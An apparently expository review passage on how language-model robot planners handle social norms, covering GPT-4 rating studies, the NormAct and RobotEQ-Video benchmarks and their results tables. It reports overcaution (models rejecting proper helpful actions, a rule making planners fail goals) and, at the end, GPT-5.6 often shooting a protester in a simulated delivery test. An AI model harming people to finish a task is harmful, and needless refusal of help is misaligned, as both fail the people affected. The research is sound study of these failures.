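In one study, people watched 16 videos, such as one of a robot knocking a box off a table, and rated whether the robot should then apologize, explain itself, ask for help and so on. GPT-4 gave its own ratings after reading descriptions of the videos, and these had an average correlation of 0.82 with people's. In another study, the ratings were of how desirable, intentional and surprising a behaviour was, and the correlation was 0.83.

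The third study concerned behaviours that people judge differently depending on whether a human or a robot performs them. The researchers compared how ratings changed between human and robot actors, so a model could do well only if its ratings shifted in the same direction as people's. GPT-4's correlation was 0.64 for how intentional the behaviour seemed, 0.20 for how desirable it was, and 0.03 for how surprising it was. The models tended to give the same score whoever was acting. A planner with this weakness would be poor at judging when a robot should depart from human custom.

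The high correlations in the other studies show that the model puts situations in much the same order as people do, but they would not fall if it rated everything too highly. On a five-point scale, GPT-4 rated remarks that describe what is happening or announce the next action 1.8 points higher than people did, so a robot that followed its ratings would talk too much.

When GPT-4 received frames from the videos instead of descriptions, it described only half of the situations correctly, and the average correlation fell to 0.57. It missed, for example, that people had to step out of the way because the robot had driven too close to them. These results are now outdated because current models are much better at interpreting images. But better vision would not necessarily have fixed the third result, because the text descriptions already specified whether the actor was a robot.

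### Reaching the goal and breaking the norm

The experiments described so far had models rate or predict behaviour. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested what planners do when a norm applies and nobody mentions it. It used 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of eleven everyday tasks. In every scene, the planner could reach its goal by respecting a norm or by breaking it. In one, the planner has to reach a rubbish bin across the road and can use the crosswalk or walk straight over.

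The planner received a first-person image, a copy with the objects numbered, the goal, and a list of available actions such as "speak to", "open door" and "rest". It returned a sequence of actions, received the result, and had up to three rounds to finish. Zhao and colleagues scored only the actions, so a planner got no credit for writing that it should be polite. They checked beforehand that each scene had a solution that achieved the goal and respected the norm.

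GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each attempted every scene under three conditions: with no guidance, with a broad reminder such as "Please follow traffic rules", and with the specific rule, such as to use the crosswalk. These are the percentages of attempts that respected the norm, averaged over the three models:

| What the norm required | No guidance | Broad reminder | Specific rule |
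|---|---|---|---|
| Cross at the crosswalk | 37.3 | 42.7 | 38.7 |
| Join the end of the queue | 9.3 | 35.3 | 32.0 |
| Ask directions of someone who isn't in a conversation | 68.7 | 74.0 | 92.7 |
| Speak to the person in the way before taking a toy | 38.0 | 90.0 | 97.0 |
| Go up to someone before talking to them | 33.3 | 31.3 | 74.7 |
| Turn off the tap | 21.3 | 56.7 | 53.3 |
| Put the mop back | 0.0 | 10.7 | 50.0 |
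| Wash the used bowl | 0.0 | 0.0 | 42.7 |
| Stay out of a private bedroom | 0.7 | 16.7 | 71.3 |
| Ask a host for a drink instead of taking one | 56.0 | 93.3 | 100.0 |
| Let an older person sit down first | 7.3 | 32.0 | 49.3 |
| All tasks | 24.7 | 43.9 | 63.8 |

Without guidance, the planners reached the goal in 67.4% of attempts, respected the norm in 24.7%, and did both in 20.3%. The most common outcome, in 779 of 1,650 attempts, was to reach the goal but break the norm. The planners did both in 34.5% of attempts when given the broad reminder and in 50.6% when given the specific rule.

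So the planners could often behave well, but usually didn't until something in the prompt mentioned good behavior. The broad reminder, "Please follow traffic rules", is particularly informative because it doesn't say what to do, so it works only if the model already knows some traffic rules.

The low scores don't all have the same cause. Stating the rule barely changed how often planners used the crosswalk, so ignorance of the rule can't explain most of those failures. The planners may have had trouble working out a route with actions that mostly send the agent to an object. The failures with the mop and the bowl are different because those objects need attention only after the goal is complete. An attempt ends once the planner decides that it has finished, and a planner told to eat some bread may reasonably consider the task over when the bread is gone. Neglecting to clean up would be annoying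 in a home, but walking into someone's bedroom is worse.

A rule can also make a planner too cautious. Adding the rule against interrupting to the prompt raised the share of attempts that avoided interrupting from 68.7% to 92.7%, but the share that also achieved the goal fell from 56.0% to 42.7%. In half of the attempts with the rule, the planner didn't interrupt the conversation but also didn't manage to ask anybody else for directions.

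### What the planners failed to notice

To find out what kind of help the planners needed, Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro three further kinds of text. One was a description of the relevant part of the scene, written by a person. Another was a set of five norms that software retrieved from NormBank, a collection of more than 150,000. The last was a short cue from NormPredictor, a small model that they had trained to look at the image and suggest which norm applied. These are the results for all 550 scenes:

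| Text added to the goal | Reached the goal | Respected the norm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Broad reminder | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Specific rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |
| Scene description | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| Retrieved norms | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| Generated cue | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |

Describing the scene improved compliance with the norms nearly as much as stating the rule did, while the retrieved norms hardly helped. Gemini 3 Pro therefore seems to have already learned most of the norms. It was also given the image, but the queue or bedroom shown there didn't change the action it chose.

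Some of the descriptions, however, contained strong hints. The one for the bedroom included the instruction "consider whether you should enter", which almost gives the answer. Even a neutral sentence such as "several people are standing in line" selects one fact from a crowded image, and a model can infer that the fact matters. So the experiment shows that planners need help to recognize what is relevant, but not that they failed to see the queue. Nobody checked whether the retrieved norms suited the scenes, so they may have done badly because they were the wrong norms.

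NormPredictor is the most practical of these aids, because a robot could run it without a person to describe each scene. It named the right norm in 67.3% of cases. But Zhao and colleagues had trained it on 1,100 artificial images of the same eleven tasks, which covered every norm in the test, so the result doesn't show whether it could recognize an unfamiliar one. Naming the right norm also wasn't always enough. NormPredictor did so in 94% of bedroom scenes, yet Gemini 3 Pro respected the norm and achieved the goal in only 16% of them. When the researchers gave NormPredictor only the goal, without the image, the overall share of scenes in which the norm was respected and the goal achieved fell to 15.8%, lower than with no cue at all.

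The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, assign a cause to each failure in the main experiment. Without guidance, failure to recognize that a norm applied accounted for 47.3% of all attempts, or about three fifths of the failures. With the specific rule, that share fell to 12.5% of attempts, while failures to balance the norm against the goal rose from 6.8% to 21.9%. The labels are rough. A researcher checked 120 of them and agreed with 80.8%, but could see the model's label while deciding. Still, the labels fit the more reliable evidence from the reminders and descriptions.

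Adding a belief estimator to these planners would not have fixed most of this, because none of the eleven tasks depends on a false belief. In the bedroom task, a friend wants his ball, and the planner can see it through an open door. An estimator could infer, correctly and with complete confidence, that he wants the ball and doesn't know where it is, but both facts would favour going in to get it. To follow the norm, the planner has to recognize that the room is private and tell him where the ball is instead.

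A broader kind of mental-state inference might help, such as estimating how the room's owner would feel about finding a robot there. But the software would first have to consider her, and she may not even appear in the picture. Wagner and colleagues describe this noticing step, which comes before any inference about her mind. However, a planner that always notices a queue could still fail to tell the woman that her medicine had been moved, so NormAct is not evidence that robots can do without tracking beliefs.

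NormAct is also limited for robotics because its prompts describe the planner as an agent that lives in a town and gets hungry, thirsty and tired. It therefore tests whether a model would act like a considerate person. A robot doesn't need the last seat on a bench, and it may have stronger reasons than a person to stay out of a bedroom. The scenes are also artificial, each model attempted each scene only once per condition, and Zhao and colleagues warn that their norms aren't universal. Stronger models released since then may detect more without prompting.

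### Acting without being asked

In NormAct, the planner always has a task. A household robot will also see things nobody has asked it to deal with, such as a woman wobbling on a ladder, and must decide whether to step in. *RobotEQ-Video* (Che, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell which unrequested actions would be appropriate. The dataset has more than 2,000 short videos from a robot's point of view, 818 real and the rest generated, and over 16,000 labels for possible actions. Each model judged from the video whether each proposed action was appropriate.

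The best of 48 models, GPT-5.6-Luna, scored 79.5 out of 100 on an average of several measures of agreement with people, moderately below the human average of 86.9. The test covers only fairly clear cases, because the researchers discarded actions on which the annotators disagreed. All eight annotators were students in China judging scenes with Chinese characters, so people elsewhere might expect different behavior from a robot.

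GPT-5.6-Luna differed from people mainly in being too strict. It rejected about 85% of the improper actions, nearly as many as people did (88%), but accepted only 74% of the proper ones, compared with about 91% for people. Most of the other large commercial models were also too strict, although some small models accepted almost everything. A robot with GPT-5.6-Luna's judgement would seldom intrude, but it would too often fail to help when people wanted it to.

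This is almost the opposite of the result in NormAct, where planners pursued their goals and ignored the norms. The models and scenes differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the form of the question may explain part of the difference. Asking a model whether an action is proper already signals that propriety matters, much as the broad reminder did. A planner choosing its own action gets no such hint. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found a related gap in Claude models, which behaved much worse as robots than in written versions of the same situations.

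Two of Che and colleagues' smaller experiments suggest ways to improve these judgements. In one, adding a written description of the fine visual details helped one open model, which agrees with NormAct's result for scene descriptions. In the other, a video generator showed what might happen if the robot carried out the action, and giving the model this video before it made its judgement improved accuracy on a sample of 400 videos. Like the prompt that had GPT-4 predict what would happen before choosing whom to help, this method gives the model possible consequences to use without requiring it to state what anyone believes.

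GPT-5.6 often shot the protester in the simulated delivery test by Kezin and colleagues, and neither what people usually do nor what they approve of explains this. Hardly any human courier would have fired, so a planner that copied typical human behavior would have been safer here than one that put the delivery first.
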